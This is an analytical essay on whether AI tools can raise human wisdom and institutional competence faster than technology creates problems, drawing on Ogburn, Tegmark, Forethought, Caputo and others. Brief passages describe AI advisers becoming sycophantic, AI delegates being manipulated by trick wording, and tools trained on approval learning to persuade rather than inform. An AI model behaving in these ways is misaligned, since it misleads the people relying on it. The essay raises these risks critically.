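# Can AI tools improve human wisdom and institutions faster than technology creates new problems?

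## What the question asks

People have worried for at least a century that technology grows faster than the judgement and institutions societies need to manage it. Language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own, have intensified this worry, but some writers argue that tools built on them can help people reason, reach agreements and govern well enough to catch up with the problems technology creates. Others reply that a tool does not make its user wiser, or that the help will come too late. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about definitions. "Wisdom" and "institutions" are loose terms, and "faster" has at least three meanings, so the same period of history can count as a success under one meaning and a failure under another.

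### Four statements of the worry

Isaac Asimov, the novelist and science writer, wrote that the saddest aspect of life at the time was that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". Today in Science History's *Isaac Asimov Quotes on Knowledge* traces the line to page 281 of *Isaac Asimov's Book of Science and Nature Quotations* (1988). He was not recommending less science, having written four years earlier that knowledge can create problems but that ignorance will not solve them.

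The biologist Edward O. Wilson gave a gloomier-sounding version at a public discussion at Harvard in September 2009. When the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years, Wilson said yes, "if we are honest and smart", according to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*. The obstacle, he said, was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", a combination he thought was approaching a point of crisis. He repeated the formula the following April in a lecture on the destruction of biodiversity, according to Harvard Gazette's *Settle down, warns E.O. Wilson* (2010). His chief example of medieval institutions was the churches, rather than governments, in an interview that the website Exopermaculture reposted.

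In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn put this worry in a form that can be checked against dates. He separated material culture (machines, buildings, goods) from the customs, laws and institutions by which people adjust to it. He argued that material culture usually changes first and that adjustment follows after a delay, which he called cultural lag. His main test was compensation for accidents at work. The common law of negligence suited farms and small workshops, where accidents were few. Industry made accidents common, but nineteenth-century courts did not hold an employer liable if the injured worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through the fault of a fellow worker. Ogburn judged that the United States needed compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870, but most of the industrial states had them only by about 1915.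 Ignorance does not explain this lag of roughly half a century, since Germany had such a scheme in 1884. The general causes of delay he listed included legislatures that met only every two years, and the fact that one class felt the need for a change that the whole society had to make.

Ogburn applied an accident rate from the 1910s to the years 1870 to 1910 and estimated that about 300,000 American men died in industrial work in that period. He admitted the figure was rough. Earlier compensation laws would probably have prevented some of those deaths, though not all, because they make accidents expensive for the employer.

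Max Tegmark, a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technology, thinks societies can no longer rely on learning from their mistakes. *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016) describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. In the past people could catch up after falling behind, as when they invented fire and later fire alarms, or cars and later seat belts. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology or strong AI, he argues, they may not recover from the first serious mistake. He blames the slow growth of wisdom largely on bad incentives. Each party does what is best for itself given what the others do (a Nash equilibrium), and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Much of what Tegmark calls wisdom is therefore the design of laws and incentives rather than individual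 good sense.

### Wisdom

Wisdom here means good judgement about what to aim for and what to do when values conflict and facts are uncertain. It includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Philosophers and psychologists have each contributed parts of this definition.

Aristotle's practically wise person deliberates well about what makes for a good life in general, not just about one part of it such as health. Robert Nozick, a twentieth-century American philosopher, listed many things that a wise person understands, including which goals matter most, what must be given up for them, what dangers threaten them and what nobody can achieve. Humility is part of wisdom but not enough for it. Many people correctly believe that they are not wise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) notes against one reading of Socrates.

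*Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues whose last author is the wisdom researcher Igor Grossmann, defines wisdom by the problems it helps people solve. These are problems that calculation can't solve, because the values at stake fit on no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, the situation keeps changing, or it lies far outside anyone's experience. Most decisions about a new technology have several of these features. People approach such problems with what the article calls object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, stories about how events may unfold, and formal procedures. There are many of these strategies and they conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost", though both are sound advice.

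Choosing among these strategies takes metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. We use it to find the information a strategy needs, to decide which strategy to follow when strategies conflict, and to check whether the result makes sense. One of the article's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a puzzling patient. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether something unusual about the case makes his expertise less relevant, and then adopts his view. None of these steps required more knowledge of cardiology. Grossmann (2024), in *Wisdom*, likewise argues that wisdom is not merely an accumulation of knowledge.

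Two disputes affect what experiments with AI tools can show about wisdom. The first is whether psychologists' scales measure practical wisdom at all. The philosopher Jason Swartwood doubts that they do, because he argues that wisdom is an ideal and data alone cannot settle what the ideal is. If he is right, a higher score for "wise reasoning" is evidence about certain habits of thought and only indirectly about wisdom. The second dispute is whether a wise person must also be good. Aristotle held that nobody can be practically wise without being good, but the contemporary philosopher Dennis Whitcomb holds that a deeply evil person could be wise. On Whitcomb's view, a tool that improved everyone's judgement would also improve the judgement of people with terrible aims. Most psychological models do count concern for the common good as a central part of wisdom, and Johnson and colleagues suggest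 that such concern often benefits people who deal with each other repeatedly or have a reputation to protect. These are reasons to expect wisdom and goodness to go together often, but they don't show that wisdom requires goodness.

### Institutional competence

Institutional competence is the ability of governments, courts, agencies and similar bodies to notice problems, decide well and carry decisions out. Political scientists have mostly studied the last of these. In *State-Building*, Fukuyama (2004) separates a state's scope (the functions it takes on) from its strength (its ability to enforce its own rules). A state may attempt a lot and achieve little. He later defined governance as a government's ability "to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", as quoted in the policy newsletter *Quality of governance*. In *What Is Governance?*, he remarks that a state could be highly impartial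 and still lack the capacity or independence to deliver services.

Katsonis, in a brief on a framework by Wu, Ramesh and Howlett, divides the ability further into analytical capacity (choosing technically sound measures), operational capacity (putting resources behind them) and political capacity (winning and keeping support). All three concern how well a body pursues its goals, while wisdom concerns whether those goals are worth pursuing. So in the definition of competence, "decide well" means deciding well given the aims the body already has.

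Ogburn's account of American forests shows how widely institutional competence and wisdom can diverge. Early settlers had more trees than they could use and needed farmland, so a policy of cutting made sense. Ogburn estimated that it stopped making sense by about 1875, yet conservation became a serious policy only after 1900. A land office in the Great Lakes region in 1890 could have surveyed on schedule, settled disputed claims fairly, caught timber thieves and taken no bribes. It would have been competent by any of the measures above while efficiently destroying a forest that the country would later regret losing. A tool that doubled the speed of its paperwork would have hastened the loss. An office could also fail in the opposite way, by seeing the need for conservation but having no inspectors.

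### A good tool and a wiser user

An AI-assisted tool is a system built on a language model that helps people do a task but leaves the decision to them. Examples include a program that summarises case files for a judge and one that estimates the probability of a drought for a water authority. A program that itself grants or refuses permits falls outside the definition. A tool is harder to classify when an official approves whatever it recommends, because the official then makes the decision only formally. Classifying such a tool requires checking how often, and why, people overrule it.

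Writers easily assume that a good tool makes its user wiser. Rodriguez and Kannan, in *Exploring artificial intelligence as a tool for enhancing wisdom*, assess AI against questionnaires that psychologists designed for people, with headings such as experience, openness and humour. They credit AI with "experience" because it can analyse large sets of data, and conclude that AI can enhance human wisdom. But they measure no people, so even if the scoring were sound, it would describe only the AI.

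Suppose a planning officer working alone judges 60 out of 100 cases soundly, and an AI tool's recommendations are sound in 80. With the tool, the officer judges 75 soundly, because the officer sometimes overrules it wrongly. A year later the tool is unavailable and the officer is back at 60. The tool gives good answers and the planning office makes better decisions with it, but the officer has become no wiser. For many purposes the 75 is what matters, since applicants care about the decision and not the officer's education. For the claim that AI improves human wisdom, the relevant figure is the officer's later 60 without the tool.

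The difference matters to philosophers because many hold that wisdom takes understanding. They think someone who knows how to live well only because somebody else said so would be unable to advise others, which is a large part of what people want from the wise. The difference also matters in practice. Formal procedures are among the strategies that a wise person has to manage, and Daphne treats a risk-scoring algorithm as one input to her decision. When a case is unusual, somebody must notice that the tool's answer does not fit it, and a person who has only ever accepted the tool's answers is poorly placed to notice. Scores for correct decisions will not measure this ability. Johnson and colleagues argue in a December 2025 draft of their article that a test of wisdom must judge the reasoning as well as the outcome, because a system can please its judges for the wrong reasons. They were writing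 about machines, but the argument applies equally to a person who copies from one.

### Three readings of "faster"

The simplest reading concerns rates. Let U be the stock of unsolved problems, p the number of new problems that arise each year and s the number that people solve each year. Then

dU/dt = p − s

where dU/dt is the speed at which the stock changes. If p is 10 and s is 8, the backlog grows by 2 a year. Ogburn feared something of this kind when he predicted that, as inventions came ever more quickly, cultural lags would pile up.

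AI tools may raise both rates, since the same technology that helps to solve problems also causes some. If tools multiply the solving rate s by a and the arrival rate p by b, the backlog shrinks only when a/b is greater than p/s, which is 1.25 with the figures above. If tools raise solving by half and new problems by 30 per cent, 12 problems are solved and 13 arise each year, so the backlog still grows, though more slowly. If new problems rise by only 10 per cent, it shrinks by 1 a year. If tools double both rates, the backlog grows by 4 a year, twice as fast as before, even though twice as many problems are solved.

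The formula counts a confusing tax form and a new pathogen as one problem each, so any serious use of it would have to weight problems by the harm they do. U also has to count the problems that exist, but institutions record only the problems they have noticed. As Ogburn saw, an existing arrangement begins to look like a lag once somebody thinks of a better one. Similarly, a tool that helped inspectors find hidden defects would lengthen their list without adding any defects.

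On the order reading, each protection must arrive no later than the danger it guards against, and speed as such hardly matters. This is the substance of Tegmark's argument, although he sums it up by saying that "Wisdom needs to progress faster". Trying to achieve this order by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is usually called differential development. Ogburn allowed that an adjustment might come before the change that called for it, but he thought this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

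On the level reading, a society can survive many unsolved problems as long as their number, U, stays below some limit. Wilson's remark about a point of crisis fits this reading best. If U starts low, it may grow for decades without disaster, but a society already near its limit may collapse during a brief bad period.

Three imaginary societies, each followed for ten years and each able to survive a backlog of up to 100, show how the answers diverge.

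| Society | New problems and solutions per year | Backlog, start to end | Rate | Order | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 arise, 12 solved | 40 to 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 10 arise, 8 solved | 50 to 70 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 10 arise; 7 solved for five years, then 15 | 90 to 80, with a peak of 105 | Yes, over the decade | Yes | No |

Society A solves more problems than it creates every year, but one of its problems is an engineered disease that appears in year three, and the vaccine isn't ready until year six. Society B falls further behind each year, but it has protected itself in time against the few dangers that could ruin it, and at this pace its backlog of lesser problems will take 25 years to reach the ceiling. Society C gets excellent tools in year six, and over the decade it solves 110 problems while 100 arise. It protects itself in time against every grave danger,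 but its total backlog passes the ceiling during year four, before the tools arrive. Someone who compared only the first and last years would call C a success.

The right reading depends on the harm. The order reading, which requires protection to come first, is too strict for most harms. Compensation laws came half a century late and people died needlessly, but American society recovered and improved the laws. For such harms, it is reasonable to ask whether we solve problems faster than new ones arise, and whether the total stays bearable. If a harm would leave nobody to learn from it, a good average is no help, and Tegmark's demand that protection come first seems hard to resist. People disagree about how many dangers are of this kind, and their answers will often decide which evidence about AI tools they find reassuring.

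## The case that AI tools can solve problems faster than they arise

Writers who expect AI tools to solve problems faster than they arise rarely present their case as a formal argument, but most rely on the same four premises.

1. Many failures of governance come from a shortage of attention, information and skilled clerical work.
2. Language models make these things cheap.
3. The tools can be ready early enough to matter.
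4. Each good tool makes the next one easier to build.

If all four premises are true, people solve more problems every year, and some protections arrive before the dangers they guard against. The first two are factual claims that researchers can test now. The third is a forecast about dates, which anyone can check for each tool, though often only after the fact. The fourth is also a factual claim, but it could easily be true of some kinds of tool and false of others. The conclusion also depends on how many new problems AI creates, which none of the premises covers.

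### Where governments run short

Government backlogs are the clearest evidence for the first premise. Unanswered public records requests to American federal agencies rose from 69,000 in 2010 to nearly 270,000 in 2024, according to figures that David Cullier, director of a press freedom centre, gave for the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency*. Over the same years, the share of requests that agencies granted in full fell from 38 to 12 per cent. *Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, reports that 11.3 million visa applications are still waiting for a decision.

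The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air that took three years and changed one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments, and they published a 200-page preamble where the law requires a "concise general statement". Caputo explains such cases by what he calls the capability-accountability trap. New technologies bring problems that only specialised agencies can handle, but the more specialised an agency becomes, the less judges, legislators and voters can follow what it does. During a technical case about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts could not judge the science, so they checked the procedure and demanded fuller records and reasons. These demands made individual decisions easier to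 review, but together they made government slower and harder to understand.

However, an agency may release fewer records because it has too few clerks or because it would rather not release them, and faster clerks would fix only the first problem. Caputo's history of the railways describes a similar case. Between 1850 and 1890 American track grew from 9,000 to 166,000 miles, and in 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose specialists could work with statistics and uniform accounts as the railways did. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never clearly given the commission power to set rates, and Congress did not do so until 1906. In the meantime, the commission's binding constraint (the factor that limits a result, so that improving anything else changes little) was legal authority, which better statistics would not have supplied. Broughel (2026), in *A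 Busier Government, Not a Better One*, suspects that today's binding constraint is the incentives of officials.

The first premise is therefore probably true of only some offices. Researchers could find out which ones by giving extra clerks or a good tool to some branches of an agency and not to others, then checking whether decisions get better as well as faster.

### From cheap copies to cheap intelligence

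An early version of the second premise concerned books. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and political thinker, traced modern democracy back to the printing press, which "multiplies indefinitely, and at a small expense, copies of any work". In his account, cheap copies spread knowledge, and people who understood more about politics wanted different governments. He admired the Americans for peacefully framing their own. He also credited the new mathematics of probability, his own field, with showing which forms of election work well.

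Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *Building Political Superintelligence* that printing made information cheap and that AI now makes it easy to find, analyse and understand. He cites research by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that where American newspapers covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about the candidates and voted less by party, and legislators worked harder. Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see facts and trade-offs more clearly and act on them.

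In the information layer, AI informs voters and helps governments use data, spot problems and hear from citizens. Models still have political slants and sometimes rely on poor sources. The representation layer gives each citizen an automated delegate that watches council meetings, files comments on proposed rules, claims benefits and tracks what elected representatives do between elections. Voters have never had time for this, and their inattention lets politicians pursue their own goals. (Séb Krier similarly proposes that personal AI agents bargain on people's behalf.) Such delegates can drift from their instructions or be manipulated by trick wording, and they run on the machines of the company that made the model. Hall wonders what a delegate would do if its user asked it to file a complaint against that company.

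Hall hopes the governance layer will be the answer, though he calls it the most speculative of the three. AI companies have published principles for their models, but each company interprets and enforces its own principles and can rewrite them at any time. Hall suggests conditional promises, as in arms control, where a company would accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work once its competitors had accepted the same.

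The analogy with printing supports this case if solutions only have to outpace problems eventually, but weakens it if they have to keep up throughout. Printing probably left societies better able to solve their problems, but the benefits took about two centuries. Hall's own list of what happened in between includes riots, massacres, propaganda and war. Condorcet wrote his tribute to printing while hiding from the French revolutionaries he had helped to power. Hall concedes that societies probably can't wait 200 years this time, and that a few companies control AI and can alter it remotely, which no one could do to a printed book. He also accepts that no amount of intelligence will resolve a conflict of values. Hall discloses paid advisory work for Meta and two other companies.

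### Governments that work in minutes

Luukas Ilves, once the Estonian government's chief information officer, told the podcast ChinaTalk that language models can add to the digital services that Estonia and Singapore already run. Older software handles services with fixed rules, such as a change of address. It can't handle a café's request to put tables on the pavement, because somebody must look at photographs of the street and judge the risks. Language models can read untidy material of this kind. New York's restaurants wait about a year and a half for that permission, and the interviewer, Jordan Schneider, estimated that eight of the nine steps were form-filling or something like it.

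Ilves and his colleagues call their vision the agentic state, after AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Within about five years, he says, governments that adopt it well could complete almost any service, including building permits, in a minute, and set up a new service within a day of a flood or an invasion. He expects staffing to force governments to act. In much of the rich world the average age of teachers, doctors and back-office staff is over 50, so he asks whether governments can automate as fast as their staff retire. A second pressure is agentic flooding, the surge of applications and requests that offices receive once writing them with AI takes almost no effort. Ilves fears that many governments will respond by raising barriers, such as compulsory visits in person, when they should redesign the service.

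Ilves says that only a small share of governments actively want what he envisions, and that the risks are real. His vision also goes beyond AI-assisted tools. If software grants building permits, the state may become more competent without anyone in it exercising more judgement. Ilves would probably not count this as an objection, because he presents the automation of most government work as a public good.

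Caputo would keep officials, judges and legislators involved. As Broughel quotes him, he defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and he thinks AI could improve each of these functions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* applies AI on both sides of the trap. Agencies would use it to process masses of claims and comments, while courts, Congress and the public would use it to translate the technical record and find the assumptions behind a conclusion. For the air-quality rule, a judge's clerk might ask which studies the new number rests on and how much it would change without them, which once took a specialist to answer. Decisions would then become easier to understand even as they grew more complex.

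Caputo adds three legal rules, because agencies could hide behind AI as easily as explain themselves with it:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- If an update changes the system so much that it amounts to changing the rule, the agency would have to go through a public process again.
- Judges would defer to an agency only if it had audited its AI to a set standard, and would no longer defer to expertise as such.

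Caputo expects the total burden of procedure to fall because an agency can reuse one audit across thousands of decisions. He believes that existing systems could support this scheme after testing in each field. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay from a Harvard law journal, also argues that current models can help with rule-making. Caputo considers it speculative that courts might one day verify the substance of an AI-assisted decision, and he is unsure whether politics will allow any of these changes. When Broughel objected that agencies might merely produce better-looking justifications, Caputo conceded that legal reform is probably necessary, but replied that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check on agencies directly. In an earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Caputo warned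 that officials may be unable to tell whether an AI's decision serves their interests, and that a government may lose legitimacy by handing decisions over.

The second premise is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can compare the time, cost and quality of the same clerical task with and without a model. Such a test would not show that attention has become less scarce, since a minister still has the same number of hours to read summaries, however good they are.

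### Forethought's toolbox

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, calls rapid AI progress the greatest present driver of existential risk. Existential risk is roughly the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Forethought also thinks some uses of AI could reduce this risk, and sorts them into three groups, following the order in which people would deal with any danger.

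Three kinds of AI tools could help society handle new problems. Epistemic tools, such as forecasters, fact-checkers and aids to moral philosophy, help people find out what is true or likely. Coordination tools help groups find, make or verify agreements, for instance by negotiating for them or checking that nobody cheats on a treaty. Tools aimed at particular risks might automate research on making AI systems safer, strengthen computer security, or screen orders to stop someone from getting the ingredients of a new pandemic virus.

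Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) makes these ideas more concrete by describing about twenty imagined tools, grouped into five clusters.

The most detailed proposal is a forecaster that anyone could query as easily as a search engine. It appears in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), in the piece on strategic-awareness tools. A user might ask, "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" That question has no definite answer, so the tool would first turn it into several that do, such as whether a British laboratory will have a model in the top ten of a named ranking. For each one, it would base a starting estimate on the outcomes of similar past cases, then search for evidence that should move the estimate up or down. It would return calibrated probabilities (events rated at 70 per cent should happen about seven times in ten) and a note on how the precise questions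 may differ from what the user meant.

Both that translation and the estimate can go wrong. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, but acknowledges that models often fail to notice when a question is unlike anything they have seen. Past cases are least useful for novel questions, which are often the most important. A good record on ordinary questions might persuade a government to trust the tool on a novel question that it handles badly.

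Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) is about collective epistemics, or how people work out together what to trust. It describes a reliability tracker that would collect a politician's or company's statements on a topic, compare them with what proved true, and add a warning if the record is bad. Only checkable claims can count towards the score, though, so a commentator who is right about 300 prices and dates might earn a good rating and then use it to promote a baseless claim about how a war will end. People could also come to trust the tracker before it was reliable enough to deserve that trust.

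A guardian angel is one of the "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools that help one person decide better in the moment. It warns its owner when they are about to do something regrettable. It would need to watch what the person is doing, such as writing a furious reply to a colleague, and have some idea of what they will endorse next week. Ben Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* makes a hopeful case for AI advisers, but he worries that they may become sycophantic and entrench what people already believe, and that nobody will be able to check whether the advice was wise. A guardian angel's advice is especially hard to check because someone who heeds the warning never learns what would have happened otherwise, so the tool gets little evidence about its mistakes.

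The coordination cluster includes an automated negotiator that hears each side in confidence. Suppose a water authority would pay up to 50 million for land that farmers would sell for 40 million. If each side bluffs in face-to-face talks, they may never agree. A neutral system that knew both limits could propose 45 million at once. But because the farmers expect it to split the difference, they have a reason to report 48 million, and the authority has a reason to report 42 million. If both do so, the system will miss a deal that was possible. Its designers would have to give both sides a reason to report honestly, which clever software alone does not guarantee.

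Assurance and privacy tools address agreements that fail because the parties don't trust each other. For example, two countries might both be willing to limit the size of the AI systems they train if each could be sure the other was doing the same, but refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. An AI inspector could read the records on site and report only whether the limit had been kept. The scheme fails if a country runs a secret data centre or tampers with the inspector, or if the inspector leaks what it has read.

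### Getting the protection in first

Most of these tools would probably exist eventually without extra effort. Forethought accepts that markets will supply valuable applications soon after they become possible, and finds it hard to imagine bringing one forward by decades. Extra effort may bring fashionable or lucrative tools forward by a few weeks or months, and neglected ones by many months or even years. Forethought argues for differential development because it claims that even these modest gains can let a protection arrive before the danger it guards against instead of after it.

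The claim is easier to judge in symbols. Let D be the date when a danger arrives, P the date when a tool against it becomes possible, and L the adoption lag, the time between a tool becoming possible and institutions using it in real work. The protection is late by

G = P + L − D

and it is in time if G is zero or less. Bringing the tool forward by s months reverses the order only if G lies between 0 and s. If the tool was already going to be early, or was going to be five years late, the effort changes nothing about the order, although a less late protection may still limit the harm.

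Nobody knows G for most dangers. If a protection is equally likely to arrive at any time from 24 months before the danger to 24 months after it, speeding it up by 3 months has a 3 in 48 chance, or about 6 per cent, of moving it from after the danger to before it. When AI progress is fast, many capabilities arrive close together. If the range narrows to 6 months either way, the same speed-up has a 3 in 12 chance, or 25 per cent. This seems to be the strongest argument for small speed-ups, and it depends on L. Faster AI brings D and P forward together, but committees and procurement rules may leave L unchanged, in which case protections arrive later relative to dangers.

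Forethought proposes four ways to bring a tool forward:

- Prepare the data, for example a collection of known errors in decision-making, together with tests that score how well a system does the task. Good tests allow fast automatic learning and give developers a target.
- Improve the scaffolding, the software and instructions around a model that help it with a particular job. The next model may make this work obsolete, but it still pays if it covers a critical period.
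- Steer computing power. As AI does more of the research, progress on a tool depends increasingly on how much computing power somebody assigns to it, so the support of company leaders and governments matters.
- Remove barriers that have nothing to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface, a poor reputation or an institution that isn't ready. This is the only one of the four that works directly on L.

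Forethought argues that people can often do this work unilaterally, while delaying a dangerous technology may need consensus. A small team can build an AI forecasting tool without asking anyone, but a pause in AI development has to bind people who do not want it. Forethought thinks that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be making such applications a focus.

The claim applies better to building tools than to using them. A treaty monitor is useless until the treaty's parties accept it. All the coordination tools are meant to produce consent, but somebody must first agree to try them. Even inside one organisation, Forethought notes, adoption takes a particular person willing to stake their reputation on the tool. People with worse aims can also build tools without consent.

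In the October 2025 talk *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the chief executive of Elicit, which sells AI tools for searching and interpreting research, asked how much time remains. The talk describes a common picture in which AI begins to do AI research, progress accelerates, and systems far beyond human ability arrive perhaps 6 to 12 months later. Tools that people do not trust by then may come too late.

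On this view, to be fast enough, builders must improve both the reasoning of the whole public and the best thinking anyone can do. Community Notes, which lets readers attach context to misleading posts on the social network X, is an example of the first. Coverage is thin because people have to write the notes, but X had already accepted one written by an AI. As an example of the second, an AI mediator might talk to every member of a group at once and look for a decision they can all accept, so that the loudest person no longer wins. The speaker, who has a commercial interest in a confident answer, thought adoption might be the most important task and did not know whether people would become wise enough in time.

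### Tools that help to build tools

The fourth premise matters most if technology keeps producing more problems each year. Suppose that 10 problems arise in the first year and people solve 8 of them. The number of new problems then grows by 5 per cent a year, while better tools raise the number solved by 10 per cent a year. Solutions overtake new problems in the sixth year, after the backlog has grown by about 6. If the tools raise solutions by 10 per cent only once, solutions never catch up.

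Progress on these tools may compound to some extent. Another essay on Goldhaber's blog, *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, explains how records of who wrote a document and where it came from make later tools easier to build, such as one that traces a claim to its source or one that checks an author's record for honesty. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers AI that does much of the development itself. Forethought thinks weak models were the main obstacle to good epistemic tools two years earlier, but that by the time of writing the obstacle was increasingly that nobody had put in the work. It thinks several useful applications were already possible but unbuilt. Once AI can do that work, anyone willing to pay for the computing power can have strong tools quickly.

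The next obstacles are trust and the lack of what Forethought calls ground truth, an independent way to tell a good answer from a bad one. A forecasting system can train on its own record because events either happen or don't, but conceptual research mostly lacks such a check. People are bad at judging on the spot whether an explanation has clarified something or only pleased them, so a system that learns from their approval may learn to persuade. This is a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody optimises for it. Forethought calls the result epistemic misalignment. Tools could steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing, and if earlier tools help to judge later ones, a small error may grow. The group's most extreme example is humanity handing the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious.

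The fourth premise looks most plausible where answers can be checked. Researchers can test it there by tracking whether each generation of forecasters takes less human work to build than the one before. The premise looks weakest for the decisions that call for wisdom, in which values conflict and nobody can list the outcomes. A society might have excellent forecasts of what each policy would do and still be little better at choosing among policies.

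### Who gains and who decides

Writers who make this case also raise many of the objections to it. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power. Forecasting and scenario tools could help schemers plan, and if the best results go to whoever buys the most computing power, the rich could use foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought's best guess is that strategic-awareness tools do more good than harm if many people have them, but it considers this judgement worth revisiting.

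Rulers have until now needed the cooperation of clerks, police and analysts, who can shirk, leak or refuse. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* explains how AI could weaken this check by monitoring subordinates or replacing them. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. This should worry optimists both because an authoritarian state got a capable oversight tool early and because officials got rid of the tool because it worked. An honest government that wanted to expose corruption would face the same resistance.

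Early choices may also become permanent. People may keep trusting a mediocre or slanted tool because they adopted it first and it keeps recommending itself over better rivals. Forethought would counter this with open systems that outsiders can audit. It worries more about commitment tools, which bind their users to carry out a promise or a threat. Rivals might race to bind themselves to threats to extort concessions, or humanity might fix some arrangement before it is wise enough to choose well. If the settlers who cleared America's forests had had a system that enforced clearing forever, the country could not have changed course around 1900.

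## The case that tools do not make people wiser

Someone can accept that language models make clerical work cheap and still doubt that people will become wiser or govern themselves better. Sceptics give four reasons, often mixed together. Wisdom may come only from experience and character. People may lack the motivation or attention to use good tools well. Officials may want the wrong things or face conflicting values. And institutions may be partly ways for people to relate to one another, which faster processing would not improve. A good reply to one argument may not answer the others.

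### Experience and character

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who has invented writing and offers it to King Thamus as an elixir of memory and wisdom. Thamus predicts instead that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory, and that they will read many things without a teacher and so appear wise when they are not. He also thinks Theuth is a bad judge of writing, because inventors are too fond of their inventions to see the harm in them.

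Thamus was probably right about memory, since few literate people can recite long poems as trained oral poets could. The loss has been bearable because the books stay available. His point about the appearance of wisdom is more serious for AI. A reader of a book has to find the relevant passage and apply it, whereas a language model writes a fluent answer to the user's exact question, so the user can hold an informed-sounding opinion without having read anything else.

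Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* suggests why reading might not be enough to make people wise. Aristotle observes that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. Mathematics deals with universals, while practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars, which people gain only through experience, and "it is length of time that gives experience". A new magistrate may fully accept that a punishment should fit the offence and still not see which details in the case file matter.

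Elsewhere in the work, Aristotle says that people ruled by their feelings get no practical benefit from studying how to act, whether they are young in years or only in character. They can have all the relevant knowledge and still fail to act on it.

The reasons to doubt AI tools depend on whether a person lacks experience or character. If a magistrate lacks experience, a tool can supply some of it by showing how hundreds of similar cases turned out or by inventing cases to practise on. This might compress several years of learning into one. But records contain only what somebody thought worth writing down, and nobody has to live with a mistake in an invented case. If the magistrate lacks character, more information will hardly help, because people who write furious letters at midnight usually know that they shouldn't. A program that warns them, like the guardian angel Forethought imagines,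 would mainly help those who want restraint in their calmer moments and are willing to set limits in advance, since others would switch it off.

The best reply is that procedures have improved people's conduct without changing their character. A surgical checklist makes the team confirm the patient's name and the side of the body before the first cut, which protects the patients of careless surgeons most. Double-entry bookkeeping makes theft easier to spot, even if clerks are no more honest. The compensation laws that Ogburn studied made accidents expensive for employers, whether or not employers grew kinder. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), from the economic historian Brad DeLong's blog, attributes modernity less to heroic individuals than to a "slow, steady accretion of social machinery". On this view, much of a society's apparent gain in wisdom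 comes from better procedures, and an AI tool is another such procedure.

The reply works for conduct, but accepting it means giving up the claim that tools make people wiser. Someone still has to decide what a procedure is for and notice when it does not fit the case. DeLong's post lists the bureaucratic machinery of the Holocaust among the dangers of large impersonal systems. Its procedures served a monstrous end efficiently, and more efficient ones would have done more harm. So Aristotle's argument still applies to the choice of aims and to unusual cases. Experiments can answer the separate question of whether people who rely on tools lose judgement they already have.

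### Motivation and attention

A tool can also fail because its user has nothing serious to do with it. Borretti (2026), in *Human Bottlenecks*, tries to explain why plans to multiply people's abilities with software keep returning and disappointing. His first explanation is that people often lack the "serious context of use" that the researcher Andy Matuschak says a tool needs. Borretti argues that most people who want an AI to write flashcards for them don't use flashcards, and that those who do would gain little from having an AI write them. He thinks that if everyone had the ghost of the mathematician John von Neumann as a tutor, most would finish one chapter and forget about it. He does not think this would be foolish, since people have little reason to learn one subject over another unless a job or project requires it. To test a proposed assistant, he suggests going through one day's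 work and asking which exact actions an AI looking over your shoulder could have taken that would have made a difference.

Borretti's second explanation is that the limits lie inside the person. He has ADHD, which makes it hard to start and finish tasks. Calendars, timers and to-do lists took him from zero to "kind of functional", but no further, while medication removed the original obstacle. He doubts that software could add the equivalent of 30 IQ points to anybody, unless an AI did all the thinking. Lack of knowledge is also a limit. Claude Shannon could see that electrical circuits might carry out Boolean algebra because he remembered that obscure branch of logic. People who know nothing about a field usually don't think to ask questions about it, and can't judge the answers.

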